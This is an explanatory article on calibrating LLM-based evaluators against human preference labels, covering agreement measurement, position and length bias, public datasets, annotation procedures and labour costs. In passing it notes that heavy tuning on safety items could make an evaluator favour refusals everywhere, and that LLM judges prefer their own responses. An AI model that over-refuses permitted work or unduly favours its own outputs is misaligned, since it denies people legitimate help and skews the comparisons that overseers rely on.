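# Tuning automatic LLM evaluators against human preference labels, and what the labels cost

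## What an automatic LLM evaluator is and how human labels come in

An automatic LLM evaluator is a large language model (LLM) prompted to judge the answers of other language models. It receives a question and two candidate answers, and returns a verdict that one answer is better or that the two tie. Chatbot developers use evaluators to compare models and to check whether a change has helped. Researchers also call them "LLM judges" or "autoraters".

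An evaluator usually replaces human readers, so its developers compare its judgments with people's and often choose or rewrite its prompt until the two match more closely. This requires human judgments, which are slow and expensive to collect. People also disagree about which answer is better, so it isn't obvious how many judgments a team needs or what it gets for the money.

### What the evaluator receives

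Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, published the prompt that they gave to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Here it is in shortened form, with one of their own test questions:

| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Be an impartial judge. Decide which assistant answers the question better, looking at helpfulness, accuracy, depth and so on. Ignore the order and the length of the answers. Explain briefly, then give a verdict: A, B or tie. |
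| Question | Benjamin buys 5 science fiction novels at $20 each, 3 history books at $30 each and 2 philosophy books at $45 each. What does he pay in total? |
| Answer A | $115 |
| Answer B | $295 |

GPT-4 picked B and called $295 correct. The right total is $280, so both answers are wrong. GPT-4 did get $280 when the researchers asked it the question without the two answers. They concluded that the wrong answers in the prompt had misled it.

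An evaluator's language model (the *base model*), prompt, output format and settings all affect its verdicts. One full choice of all of these is a *configuration*. Zheng and colleagues built pairs of very similar answers and gave each pair to GPT-4 twice, once in each order. With their default prompt, GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65.0% of the pairs. With a prompt that asked for a score for each answer, the figure fell to 51.2%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favored whichever answer came first, an error called *position bias*. A common remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice.

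The main reason to accept such errors is cost. Open-ended questions have no answer key, and older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, work badly on them (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *From Generation to Judgment*). People can judge the answers instead, but in *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowd workers $242 to test each model on 805 instructions. Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes between two anonymous chatbots, needs more than 10,000 prompts per model. Its operator, the research group LMSYS (2024), rated that cost as "very high". It put the cost of benchmarks that use an LLM evaluator at $10 to $25 per model, which is low enough for a team to repeat the test after every change to its model.

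### Comparisons, labels and agreement

A *comparison* is one prompt with its two candidate answers. A *label* is one person's verdict on one comparison. That person, the *annotator*, may be a crowd worker, a user of a chatbot website or a specialist. Dubois and colleagues first showed their annotators a few examples, including one where the instruction is to paraphrase the question "What is the capital of France?" One answer says that the capital is Paris, and the other rewords the question. The rewording should win because the instruction asked for a paraphrase, though most real comparisons are less clear.

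*Agreement* is the share of comparisons on which the evaluator's verdict matches the human label. If they match on 130 of 200 comparisons, agreement is 65%. Random guessing gives 50% when there are two possible verdicts and about 33% when ties count as a third, so an agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were treated.

A team that tunes an evaluator should split its labelled comparisons in two. It uses the *tuning set* to choose or rewrite the evaluator, and uses the *held-out set* only once, at the end, to measure the result. If a team tries fifty prompts on the same 200 comparisons and keeps the winner, part of the winner's score comes from happening to fit those 200 well, and that part will disappear on new comparisons.

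Teams can use human labels in several ways. The simplest is to run a list of candidate configurations on the tuning set and keep one that agrees well with the labels. A person or another language model can also study the comparisons where the evaluator's verdict differs from the human label, then edit the prompt's instructions to fix those disagreements. Some teams also paste labelled comparisons into the prompt as examples, as Li and colleagues describe in their survey.

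*Statistical correction* leaves the evaluator unchanged and adjusts its scores afterwards. Suppose an evaluator prefers a new model in 60% of 2,000 comparisons, and people label 200 of these. If the evaluator also prefers the new model in 60% of those 200 but people prefer it in 54%, the simplest correction subtracts six percentage points from the full result.

Finally, researchers can use labels to train the base model's weights. Zheng and colleagues did this with the open model Vicuna-13B, using 20,000 Chatbot Arena votes. *FairJudge* (2026) lists JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus among the models trained specially for judging.

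### The first checks against people

The practice took off in 2023. That March, Vicuna's developers had GPT-4 judge answers to 80 questions, showing it both models' answers in one prompt. They called the evaluation preliminary in the LMSYS post *Vicuna*. Zheng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Vicuna, then compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones on a fairly large scale.

Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, maths and coding. They collected answers from six models and paid 58 annotators, mostly graduate students, $20 for 20 questions. The annotators cast around 3,000 votes. On the first turn, with ties included, GPT-4's verdict matched that of a randomly chosen annotator 66% of the time, while two randomly chosen annotators matched each other 63% of the time. Without ties, the figures were 85% and 81%. The researchers concluded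 that a strong model could match human preferences about as well as people match one another's.

The higher figure, 85%, comes from the easier part of the data. It leaves out ties, which reduces the number of votes from 1,343 to 859. Ties here include every case where GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers. The six models also differed widely in quality, from GPT-4 itself down to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant. Agreement was about 70% for closely matched models and nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. For a team comparing this week's version of its model with last week's, the 70% figure is more relevant.

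When an annotator's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the annotator GPT-4's explanation. Annotators found the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%.

### The AlpacaEval table

In 2023, the AlpacaFarm researchers released AlpacaEval, a benchmark for which they scored a list of evaluators on the same human labels. Their table shows each evaluator's agreement with the labels, along with its price and speed. The models in it are now old, but the table is still a good first example of how labels help in choosing an evaluator.

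The labels came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Dubois and colleagues gave 34 workers a test of 25 comparisons and kept the 16 who agreed best with the researchers' own labels. They later dropped a worker whose labels matched GPT-4's only about half the time. This is a sensible way to catch random clicking, but it also tilts the human labels slightly towards GPT-4. The annotators compared answers from various models with answers from text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model. The researchers collected four labels for each of about 650 instructions, 2,596 in total.

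The *AlpacaEval* page on PyPI, the Python package index, gave these figures, among others, in 2024. The last column shows how often the evaluator picked the longer answer when the two differed clearly in length.

| Evaluator | Agreement | Price per 1,000 | Seconds per 1,000 | Picks longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, AlpacaEval prompt | 69.2% | $13.60 | 1,455 | 68% |
| Llama 3 70B (open model) | 67.5% | $0.40 | 209 | 79% |
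| GPT-4, plain prompt | 66.9% | $12.50 | 1,037 | 65% |
| GPT-4, AlpacaFarm prompt | 66.4% | $15.30 | 878 | 60% |
| One human annotator | 65.7% | $300.00 | 36,800 | 64% |
| GPT-4, LMSYS prompt | 65.3% | $13.90 | 17,982 | 74% |
| Always the longer answer | 62.2% | $0 | 0 | 100% |
| ChatGPT, plain prompt | 57.3% | $0.80 | 285 | 59% |

Producing a thousand labels took humans about ten hours of work, while the best GPT-4 configuration took 24 minutes and cost less than a twentieth as much.

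Four of the rows use GPT-4 as the base model, yet their agreement ranges from 65.3% to 69.2%. With the LMSYS prompt, GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10 and then explains the score, and the answers always appear in the same order. With the AlpacaFarm prompt, it picks the better answer directly, in batches of five comparisons. With the winning prompt, it ranks the answers, which appear in random order.

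The developers reached that winner with a little hand tuning. They started from a ranking prompt by another project, Aviary, which reached 69.1% agreement. Random order and a lower temperature (which makes a model's output less random) raised this to 69.8%, but the evaluator now picked the longer answer 73% of the time. They then reworded the prompt to reduce that rate. It fell to 68%, and they accepted a drop in agreement to 69.2%. An earlier release of *AlpacaEval* on PyPI listed a GPT-4 configuration with 71.0% agreement. It picked the longer answer 75% of the time, above the developers' guideline of roughly 70%, and the later table omits it.

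### How a person can score below a model

A human annotator does worse than GPT-4 at predicting human labels because of how the developers calculated the human row. Every comparison has four labels. The developers set one aside and checked whether it matched the majority of the other three. They repeated this for each of the four labels and averaged over all the comparisons. This is a *leave-one-out* calculation, and they scored the automatic evaluators against human majorities in the same way.

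If a comparison has the labels A, A, A and B, the human score is 75%, because each A label matches the majority of the other three labels and the B label doesn't. An evaluator that answers A scores 100%. If the labels split two against two, the human score is zero, because removing any label leaves a two-to-one majority for the other answer. An evaluator then scores 50% whichever answer it picks.

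Suppose, for example, that each annotator independently picks the more popular answer three times out of four. The majority of three annotators will then pick the popular answer 84% of the time, but a fourth annotator will match that majority only 67% of the time, close to the 65.7% in the table. An evaluator that always picked the popular answer would match the majority 84% of the time, which is the human ceiling in this case, the highest score any evaluator could get.

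So the human row measures how well one crowd worker predicts three others, and a single worker's label is noisy. GPT-4's verdicts are less noisy. With the winning prompt, a single verdict differed from the majority of GPT-4's other verdicts on the same comparison 14.6% of the time, against 34.3% for people. The more consistent judge gets the higher score even if its preferences differ somewhat from people's. Zheng and colleagues had noticed a similar effect in their own data. Without ties, the majority vote of their annotators matched individual annotators 90% of the time, compared with 81% between two individuals and 85% for GPT-4.

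### What the table leaves open

The price column covers the cost of running an evaluator but not the labels the table depends on. At $300 per 1,000, those labels cost about $780, not counting the researchers' time. That is cheap compared with hiring people for every test. At the table's rates, judging one model on 805 instructions would cost about $11 with GPT-4 and $242 with crowd workers, so the labels would pay for themselves by the fourth model. But a team could also have used the plain GPT-4 prompt without buying labels. On these figures, it would have lost 2.3 points of agreement, and label-free tuning might have recovered some of that.

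The human labels may themselves be wrong. The rule "always prefer the longer answer" requires no reading, yet its agreement score is within 3.5 points of a human annotator's. The developers suspected that this reflected their crowd-work set-up more than what people really want, and they found that their annotators often favoured style over factual accuracy. An evaluator can therefore gain agreement by copying a weakness of the annotators. The same table also compares each evaluator's ranking of nine models with the human ranking. On that test the longer-answer rule has a rank correlation of 0.27 (1 would be a perfect match), while the LMSYS prompt, only three points ahead of it on agreement, has 0.98. Nine models are too few to make much of the exact values, but the gap is large enough to matter.

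The agreement figures are also less exact than they look. With 650 comparisons, an agreement of about 69% has a standard error of roughly 1.8 points, so the true value could easily be three points higher or lower. The differences between evaluators are somewhat more certain than the individual figures, because evaluators that judge the same comparisons share some of the sampling error, but the order of the middle rows could well change with a new sample. The developers also seem to have compared their prompt variants on the same comparisons they used for the final table. That would make 69.2% a tuning-set result, and agreement on a held-out set would probably have been a little lower.

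The instructions were also "mainly" simple, according to the project's website, Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*. The PyPI page advises users to check an evaluator on their own instructions and against their own human labels, which they must first find or collect.

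## Choosing a set of human comparisons

A team can download comparisons that other people have already labelled, or have people label answers from its own models. Public labels are free and immediately available, but they record judgments of other models' answers to other questions. It often makes sense to use both, tuning on a public set to eliminate weak configurations and holding out a smaller set of the team's own comparisons for the final measurement. A tuning set that only roughly matches real use can still separate good prompts from bad ones. The held-out set needs to match closely because the team will rely on its result.

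### The main public sets

There are fewer public sets than one might expect. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. This is partly because data vendors' default terms often forbid buyers to publish the data.

The newest large set, in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, has about 140,000 votes from Arena, the website formerly called Chatbot Arena. Two smaller sets, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) from the chip maker Nvidia and MultiPref from the Allen Institute for AI, have several labels for each comparison. Two older sets are AlpacaFarm, from Dubois and colleagues, and the ratings of news summaries in *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020).

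| Set | Size | Annotators | Prompts | Labels per item | Ties | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena 140K | about 140,000 votes | website visitors | their own | 1 | yes, and "both bad" | CC-BY-4.0 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 comparisons | over 6,400 paid annotators, many of them specialists | real chatbot conversations | 3–5, of which 3 count | only through averaging | CC-BY-4.0 |
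| MultiPref | about 10,000 comparisons | crowd workers and experts | mostly from existing chat datasets | 4 | yes | ODC-By |
| AlpacaFarm | about 10,000 comparisons | 16 crowd workers | simple one-turn instructions | 1 | no | CC-BY-NC-4.0 (non-commercial) |
| SummEval | 1,600 summaries | experts and crowd workers | 100 news articles | 3 expert and 5 crowd ratings | equal ratings | MIT |

Arena's visitors type whatever they like, so its prompts are varied. About a quarter involve code and 12% are creative writing. But each comparison has only one vote, so you can't tell from the set how often two people would disagree about the same pair of answers. *Arena 140K*, the Stanford AIMS Lab catalogue entry that gives the licence in the table, reports that the same prompt is almost never used with more than one pair of models.

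About 30% of the votes come from later in a session. After each vote, the site brings in two new models and gives both the winning answer as context. A team should therefore put all votes from one session in the same set, either tuning or held-out, so that the two sets don't share parts of the same conversations.

These votes date from April to July 2025. Arena's list of research posts up to November 2026 includes a release of its past leaderboards but no newer set of text votes (Arena, 2026). Arena had counted over 82 million votes by June 2026, far more than it has shared. The first release, by LMSYS in July 2023, has 33,000 conversations with 20 models, including GPT-4 and Claude-v1, and there is little reason to tune on it now.

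HelpSteer3-Preference is more carefully labeled. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for code and fluency for other languages. They had to say which answer was better and by how much, and could not call a tie, so ties appear only where their scores average to about zero. For each comparison, Wang and colleagues kept the three labels that agreed best, and they threw out comparisons where even those three differed widely. The remaining labels are very consistent, with a weighted kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.89, where 1 is perfect. Some of that consistency comes from the filtering, so an evaluator will probably agree with these labels more often than with new annotators on unfiltered comparisons.

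MultiPref has two labels from crowd workers and two from experts for each comparison, so a team can check which group its evaluator agrees with more. SummEval allows the same check for summaries. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) shows that SummEval's experts agree with one another far more than its crowd workers do. In one example, experts gave a summary containing the phrase "caught on camera camera camera" an average fluency rating of 1.7 out of 5, and a fluent summary of the same story 5.0. Crowd workers gave the two summaries 2.8 and 3.4, respectively.

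SummEval contains ratings, so a team has to build the comparisons itself by pairing two summaries of the same article and treating the higher-rated one as preferred. Each article has summaries from 16 models, which gives 120 possible pairs per article and 12,000 in all. Because these pairs cover only 100 articles, they provide much less information than 12,000 unrelated comparisons would.

### Taste or correctness

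All these sets record which answer people preferred or rated higher. Lambert points out that a preferred answer is only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. Some benchmarks instead contain answers known to be right or wrong, and tuning on them produces a different evaluator.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer and three wrong ones. It is designed to test reward models, which score answers during a chatbot's training, but it can also test evaluators. Random guessing scores 25%. If an evaluator compares only two answers at a time, a team can pair the right answer with each wrong one.

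Malik and colleagues used different methods to decide what was right in different categories. For instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", a program checked the text. For maths, they took a majority vote among model answers and then checked every item by hand. For factual questions, about a quarter of the benchmark, two language models had to agree on whether an answer was accurate, and the researchers only spot-checked the results. An evaluator that makes the same factual mistakes as those two models would get credit for them.

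For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) made 350 harder comparisons from exam questions, logic puzzles, competition maths and coding problems. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, checked the answers against the key, kept only questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. A second model helped them remove answers that the automatic check had marked wrong only because of formatting. Because the same model wrote both answers, style is little help in telling which is right. GPT-4o did only slightly better than chance as a judge. Any team with an answer key for its own field can use this procedure to make comparisons based on correctness without hiring annotators.

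An evaluator tuned on Arena votes will learn to reward whatever wins votes, including tone, formatting and length as well as substance. For *Search Arena* (2026), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues collected about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. The number of citations in an answer influenced voters even when the cited pages didn't support its claims. An evaluator that matched those votes well would also score answers partly on their number of citations. Arena seems to recognise the problem. In July 2026 it launched a leaderboard that ranks models on factual accuracy as well as preference.

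Tuning on RewardBench 2 pushes an evaluator towards checking whether answers are correct. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) added one sentence to the evaluator's prompt for each category of question. The maths sentence told it to focus on valid reasoning and an accurate final answer. Accuracy with GPT-5.4 rose from 71.7% to 74.7% overall, and by 12 points in maths. Lail and Markham, who work for the evaluation company Composo AI, fixed the sentences before collecting any results, so they did not pick them to fit the benchmark's answers. But the maths sentence doesn't help the evaluator choose between two correct solutions when one is clear and the other is muddled. Tuning heavily on the safety items could also make an evaluator favour refusals everywhere, because each item sets one refusal against three answers that comply with a harmful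 request.

Most teams want answers that are both correct and pleasant to read. Tan and colleagues propose judging an answer first on whether it follows the instruction, then on whether it is correct, and last on its style. This order seems right for most products. A team could tune its evaluator on correctness and then check that agreement with preference labels hasn't dropped much.

A team can use the same benchmark for tuning and testing only if it splits the cases between the two. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses 100 cases from each of five RewardBench 2 categories for tuning and the other 1,263 for testing. JudgeBench is too small to split comfortably, so it is better as a final check.

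The original RewardBench, still widely quoted, is a poor choice for either job. Wang and colleagues note that the best models score above 95% on it, and that its right and wrong maths answers are formatted differently, so an evaluator could learn the formatting instead of the maths. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results when used in training.

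### Checking the fit

Before using a public set, a team should read fifty comparisons from it next to fifty of their own. Differences in subject and length usually show up quickly. Suppose a bank wants to evaluate a support chatbot whose answers are about 60 words long. Answers in HelpSteer3-Preference average 1,695 characters, or about 300 words, and usually come several turns into a conversation. An evaluator tuned on them could learn to reward detail that the bank's customers don't want.

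Filtering the comparisons can help. The Arena release includes token counts and category tags for each conversation, and it is large enough to still be useful after most of its rows are removed. A language model assigned the tags, so they are imperfect. In a test by LMArena, the model found about 70% of the prompts that larger models had marked as instruction following.

The models that wrote the answers matter as well. Lambert writes that preference data for training chatbots works best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because each model family's answers have their own patterns. The same probably holds for evaluators. Both answers in each AlpacaFarm comparison come from one fine-tuned version of LLaMA 7B, a small model from 2023. HelpSteer3-Preference uses answers from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, none of them from OpenAI or Anthropic.

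Old answers tend to contain obvious mistakes, so an evaluator can score well on them and still fail to separate two good modern answers. Fabbri and colleagues built SummEval partly to address this problem in earlier collections of summaries. They cited research showing that automatic measures agreed with one another on weak summaries and diverged on better ones. But SummEval's summaries come from models published between 2017 and 2019, and it now has the same problem. To save the work of finding prompts, a team can keep those from an old set, generate new answers with the models it is comparing, and pay people to label the answers.

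### Has the base model seen the answers?

A base model's training data may have included a public dataset and its labels, so the model could match those labels partly from memorization. If every configuration uses the same base model, memorization raises all their scores and can hide differences between prompts. If the base models differ, the team may simply pick the one that memorized the labels best.

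Malik and colleagues took precautions against a related problem. About 70% of their prompts were previously unreleased, and they checked every prompt for overlap with twenty common benchmarks. These precautions don't help with models trained after the benchmark came out in 2025. A team can compare a dataset's release date with the base model's training cutoff, though developers don't always publish the cutoff. A better test is to label some new comparisons of the same kind and keep them private. If agreement is much higher on the public set, memorization is a likely explanation.

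Public sets also overlap. RewardBench took many of its comparisons from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, so a team that tunes on MT-Bench and tests on RewardBench doesn't have a clean held-out set.

Whether the base model wrote any of the answers also matters. In September 2026 Arena reported that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. JudgeBench avoids this bias by having GPT-4o write both answers, but it selects questions that GPT-4o sometimes gets wrong, which may make the benchmark unusually hard for that model.

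### Languages

Checks against human labels are most often missing in the languages where they are needed most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used evaluators in several languages or in low-resource languages, which have little data for training models. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the evaluator with human labels or another trusted reference in at least one language, but sometimes that language was just English. One team built an evaluator for dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, then checked it only on English data because a labelled English benchmark already existed.

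Eight of the papers report no check, and three of those eight used evaluators on text in low-resource languages. One used GPT-4o alone to judge Nepali, citing earlier work on the model's language coverage as justification. Researchers who did test evaluators in such languages found problems. In one study, agreement with people fell when the evaluator scored single answers, particularly in Bengali and Odia. None of the 33 papers covers an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language.

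Public datasets do little to fill these gaps. The multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference covers 13 languages, none of them African or Indian. Chinese makes up 30% of it, while Indonesian has only about 170 comparisons. Arena's votes span more than 100 languages, but slightly over half of the votes are in English, and most other languages have only a small share.

French is better served. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website that works like Arena and had gathered more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. About 89% of its data is in French. Schools and universities use the site heavily, so science and education account for almost a third of the prompts. The data carries France's open Etalab 2.0 licence, but answers from proprietary models and some open ones may be used only for analysis and evaluation, not for training. Using those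 answers to choose between evaluator prompts appears to be allowed, but training a base model's weights on them is not.

A team working in Swahili or Nepali will almost certainly have to label its own comparisons, and an evaluator tuned in English may not work well in those languages.

| Purpose | Where to start |
|---|---|
| General chatbot, everyday questions | Arena 140K, filtered by subject and language |
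| Code or science answers | HelpSteer3-Preference |
| Comparing expert and crowd opinion | MultiPref, or SummEval for summaries |
| French | compar:IA |
| Catching factual and reasoning errors | RewardBench 2 for tuning, JudgeBench as a final check |
| Reproducing results from 2023 | AlpacaFarm |
| Low-resource languages and specialist fields | The team's own comparisons |
| Final measurement for a product | The team's own comparisons, kept private |

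## Collecting new labels: the work, the time and the price

A team that can't find suitable public comparisons has to pay people to label its own. The steps are much the same for 500 comparisons as for 50,000. Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference is a good example to follow because Wang and colleagues published their full guidelines and their rules for filtering the labels.

### Writing the guidelines

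People have different ideas of what makes an answer better, so the team has to write down which qualities matter most. Nvidia's annotators first screened out unsuitable comparisons, such as those whose prompts contained personal information, asked for medical or legal advice, or needed knowledge of events after July 2024. They then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity, wordiness and overall helpfulness. Finally, they chose the better answer and justified the choice in a sentence or two.

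The guidelines ranked helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. In one example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. An answer that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong should beat one that names England and gets both details right. The Spain answer contains more mistakes, but it tells the user what they wanted to know.

Nvidia required annotators to lean towards the shorter of two answers if they thought both were equally good. Such a rule can offset people's tendency to favour long answers, which was visible in the AlpacaEval labels. But an evaluator tuned on Nvidia's labels will learn the rule as well as the annotators' own taste.

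The team also has to decide in advance whether to allow ties, since the evaluator should have the same options as the annotators. Lambert's *Preference Data* shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without one. Forcing a choice always produces a winner, but some of those choices will be nearly random.

Good annotation guidelines can also serve as the evaluator's first prompt. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) had people and language models label hate speech in TikTok comments, and gave the models the human guidelines word for word. If a team gives its annotators and its evaluator different instructions, low agreement between them may simply reflect that difference.

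### Recruiting and testing annotators

Nvidia hired annotators through two vendors. Scale AI supplied them for general, science and coding questions, and Translated supplied them for languages other than English. The annotators worked from 77 countries and regions. More than half of those who labelled general questions were in the US, and over a third of those who labelled code were in India or Egypt.

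A smaller team can recruit directly from an online marketplace such as Prolific, which has filters for country, first language and other traits. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) accepted only people in the US or UK who spoke English as a first language and had some college education and an approval rating of at least 95%.

Self-declared expertise is a weaker filter. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked people whether the word "they" in Reddit comments was plural, generic or singular. Crowd workers who listed English language as a skill were right 68.5% of the time, and other crowd workers 69.0%. Local students who had done well in linguistics classes reached 80.8%, but there were only seven of them and the difference was not statistically significant.

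A short test is more informative. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) required crowd workers to pass one that closely copied the real task. Preference tests are harder to mark because many comparisons have no right answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* solved a similar problem by using test questions on which annotators had strongly agreed in an earlier round. A team could also use comparisons where one answer ignores the instruction or contains an obvious mistake. Choosing annotators by how often they match the evaluator would raise agreement without improving the labels.

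### Running a pilot

In a pilot, every annotator labels the same small batch, perhaps 30 to 50 comparisons, and the team reads through the disagreements, many of which come from unclear guidelines. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) describes an earlier Nvidia collection in which annotators rated answers from 0 to 4. At first, the weighted kappa for helpfulness was only 0.465. The team then worked with its vendor to settle questions such as how to rate an answer when the prompt itself was unclear. It also removed unreliable annotators and outlying ratings, and kappa rose to 0.706. Dropping the answers that people still disagreed about raised it to 0.791. Part of the improvement therefore came from discarding labels, not just from clearer instructions.

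Annotators can also find mistakes in the guidelines. Hartmann's instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many annotators labelled them generic, which prompted Hartmann to revise the categories. The language models in the same study tended to follow the instructions as written, so testing the guidelines on models alone might not have revealed the problem.

The pilot shows how long a label takes, which the team needs to know to set the budget and fair pay. It also costs money. In the TikTok study, the researchers spent 31% of their annotator pay (£72 of £234) on the screening test and the pilot.

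### Hiding the source and mixing the order

Annotators shouldn't know which model wrote which answer. Nvidia's guidelines refer to the answers only as "Response 1" and "Response 2". Annotators also had to skip prompts about the assistant's own identity, because an answer could have revealed the model.

Annotators also should not see the evaluator's verdict. Some of Zheng and colleagues' annotators were willing to change their choice after reading GPT-4's explanation, so labels collected with the verdict visible would partly measure how persuasive the evaluator is.

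People can develop a habit of picking the answer on one side, just as automatic evaluators do. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) compared personalized answers with ordinary ones and assigned them to positions A and B at random. Drawing the order separately for each annotator is best. Otherwise, if all three annotators for a comparison tend to pick the left-hand answer, their bias will favor the same answer.

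A simple check for position bias is to average the preference scores. Nvidia's scale runs from −3, where the first answer is much better, to +3, where the second is much better. The average over the whole dataset was −0.003, almost perfectly balanced. For code it was −0.128, a slight lean towards the first answer. Wang and colleagues point out that this lean could also occur if the stronger models appeared first slightly more often.

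### Overlapping labels and adjudication

Labels cost money, so it makes sense to save some for disputed items. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues started with three annotators per item and added two more only if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. This took 3.41 annotators per item on average, about a third fewer than assigning five to every item.

Some teams send disputed comparisons to *adjudication*, where a more experienced person reads the two answers and decides. Adjudication keeps comparisons that Nvidia's filtering rules for HelpSteer3-Preference would drop, but it takes an expert's time and can replace several people's preferences with one person's.

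Adjudication makes the most sense when an annotator has missed something, such as a line of code that can't run. The written justifications help the adjudicator spot these cases. If the annotators understood both answers and preferred different ones, the team should keep the split labels, because it needs them to estimate the human ceiling. Keeping them matters most in the held-out set, since real users will also disagree about some answers.

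### Throwing out bad labels

Even careful projects discard a lot of the labels they pay for. For HelpSteer2, Nvidia and its vendor excluded about half of all annotations. Hartmann dropped 23 of the 41 crowd workers who had listed English language as a skill, first removing anyone who did worse than chance on the attention checks and then keeping only the more accurate half of the rest. Since Hartmann still had to pay everyone, the cost per 100 usable labels rose from $40.98 to $93.33. The local students cost less, at $68.75 per 100.

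A team should check each batch as it arrives, looking for annotators who work implausibly fast, nearly always choose the same side or repeat the same justification. It should also compare vendors, because "much better" may not mean the same thing from each. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's annotators mostly called one answer clearly better, while Translated's gave cautious verdicts far more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, but Translated's multilingual prompts may also have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers.

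If annotators secretly use a chatbot, the team pays human rates for a model's labels, and the evaluator's agreement with those labels may rise partly because it is matching another language model. Nvidia allowed its annotators to search the web but not to use LLM tools, and both vendors took steps to enforce this.

The team should set its rules for discarding labels before it calculates how often any evaluator agrees with them. Otherwise it will be tempted to discard labels just because the evaluator got them wrong.

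### What one label costs

According to Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, as of 2026 a single human preference costs around $1 or more, and sometimes over $10, while a verdict from a strong language model costs less than one cent. In 2023, Dubois and colleagues compared $3,150 of human feedback with $70 of simulated feedback, a ratio of 45 to one. By Lambert's figures, the ratio is now more than 100 to one.

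Human labels can be cheaper than this. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, estimates that each comparison cost between $0.10 and $0.70. Annotators took from 10 seconds to 5 minutes per comparison. The TikTok researchers paid about eight cents per label, but judging whether one short comment is hateful is much quicker than reading two long answers.

Difficult material takes longer to annotate. For *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for searching text and images in specialist subjects, annotators spent about 10 minutes on each question, and a second person spent 4 minutes checking the result.

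Label prices differ mostly because of how long a label takes and who gives it. For specialists, *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, tracks the hourly pay that annotation companies advertise. In early December 2026, the site's *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* page listed a median of $50 an hour across all kinds of work. Its *AI Training Coding Jobs* page listed a median of $60 for evaluating code. Lawyers can earn much more, with recruiters offering them $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

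| Annotators | Hourly pay | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers on Prolific, US and UK | $12 | July 2025 | *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* |
| Crowd workers on Prolific | £9 | April 2026 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
| Prolific workers chosen through a pilot | $18 | June 2026 | *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* |
| Prolific workers, native English speakers | £15 | November 2026 | Hartmann |
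| University annotators working in their own subject | $7 | October 2025 | *MRMR* |
| Code evaluators, median | $60 | December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
| Maths and science specialists, US, median | $90 | December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
| Law, medicine and finance, US, median at Surge AI | $300 | December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
| Attorneys | $400 | October 2026 | PYMNTS |

The job board's figures are advertised rates, and the board earns commission on some sign-ups. The rates vary widely between companies. For finance and accounting work, Surge AI advertised a median of $180 an hour and Volga Partners $18, though such gaps may partly reflect hiring in different countries. At Mercor, another large supplier of specialists, the median for US-based *red-teaming* (trying to make a model misbehave) was $50 an hour.

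These are also the rates workers receive. A company that recruits and manages them will charge its client more, so a quote is a better basis for a budget than job adverts alone.

### Pay and conditions

Much of this labour comes from people who can't find other suitable work. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, as well as people with full-time jobs who do it on the side. Mercor says it pays its contractors more than $4 million a day. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) puts their number at 30,000, which works out to about $133 each a day.

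The work can pay well by the hour but be unreliable. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a content marketer, given the pseudonym Katya, who had lost work to AI. Mercor hired her after an interview with an AI and required her to install monitoring software. The project stopped without warning two days after she started, and a supervisor later told the workers that it was cancelled. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat.

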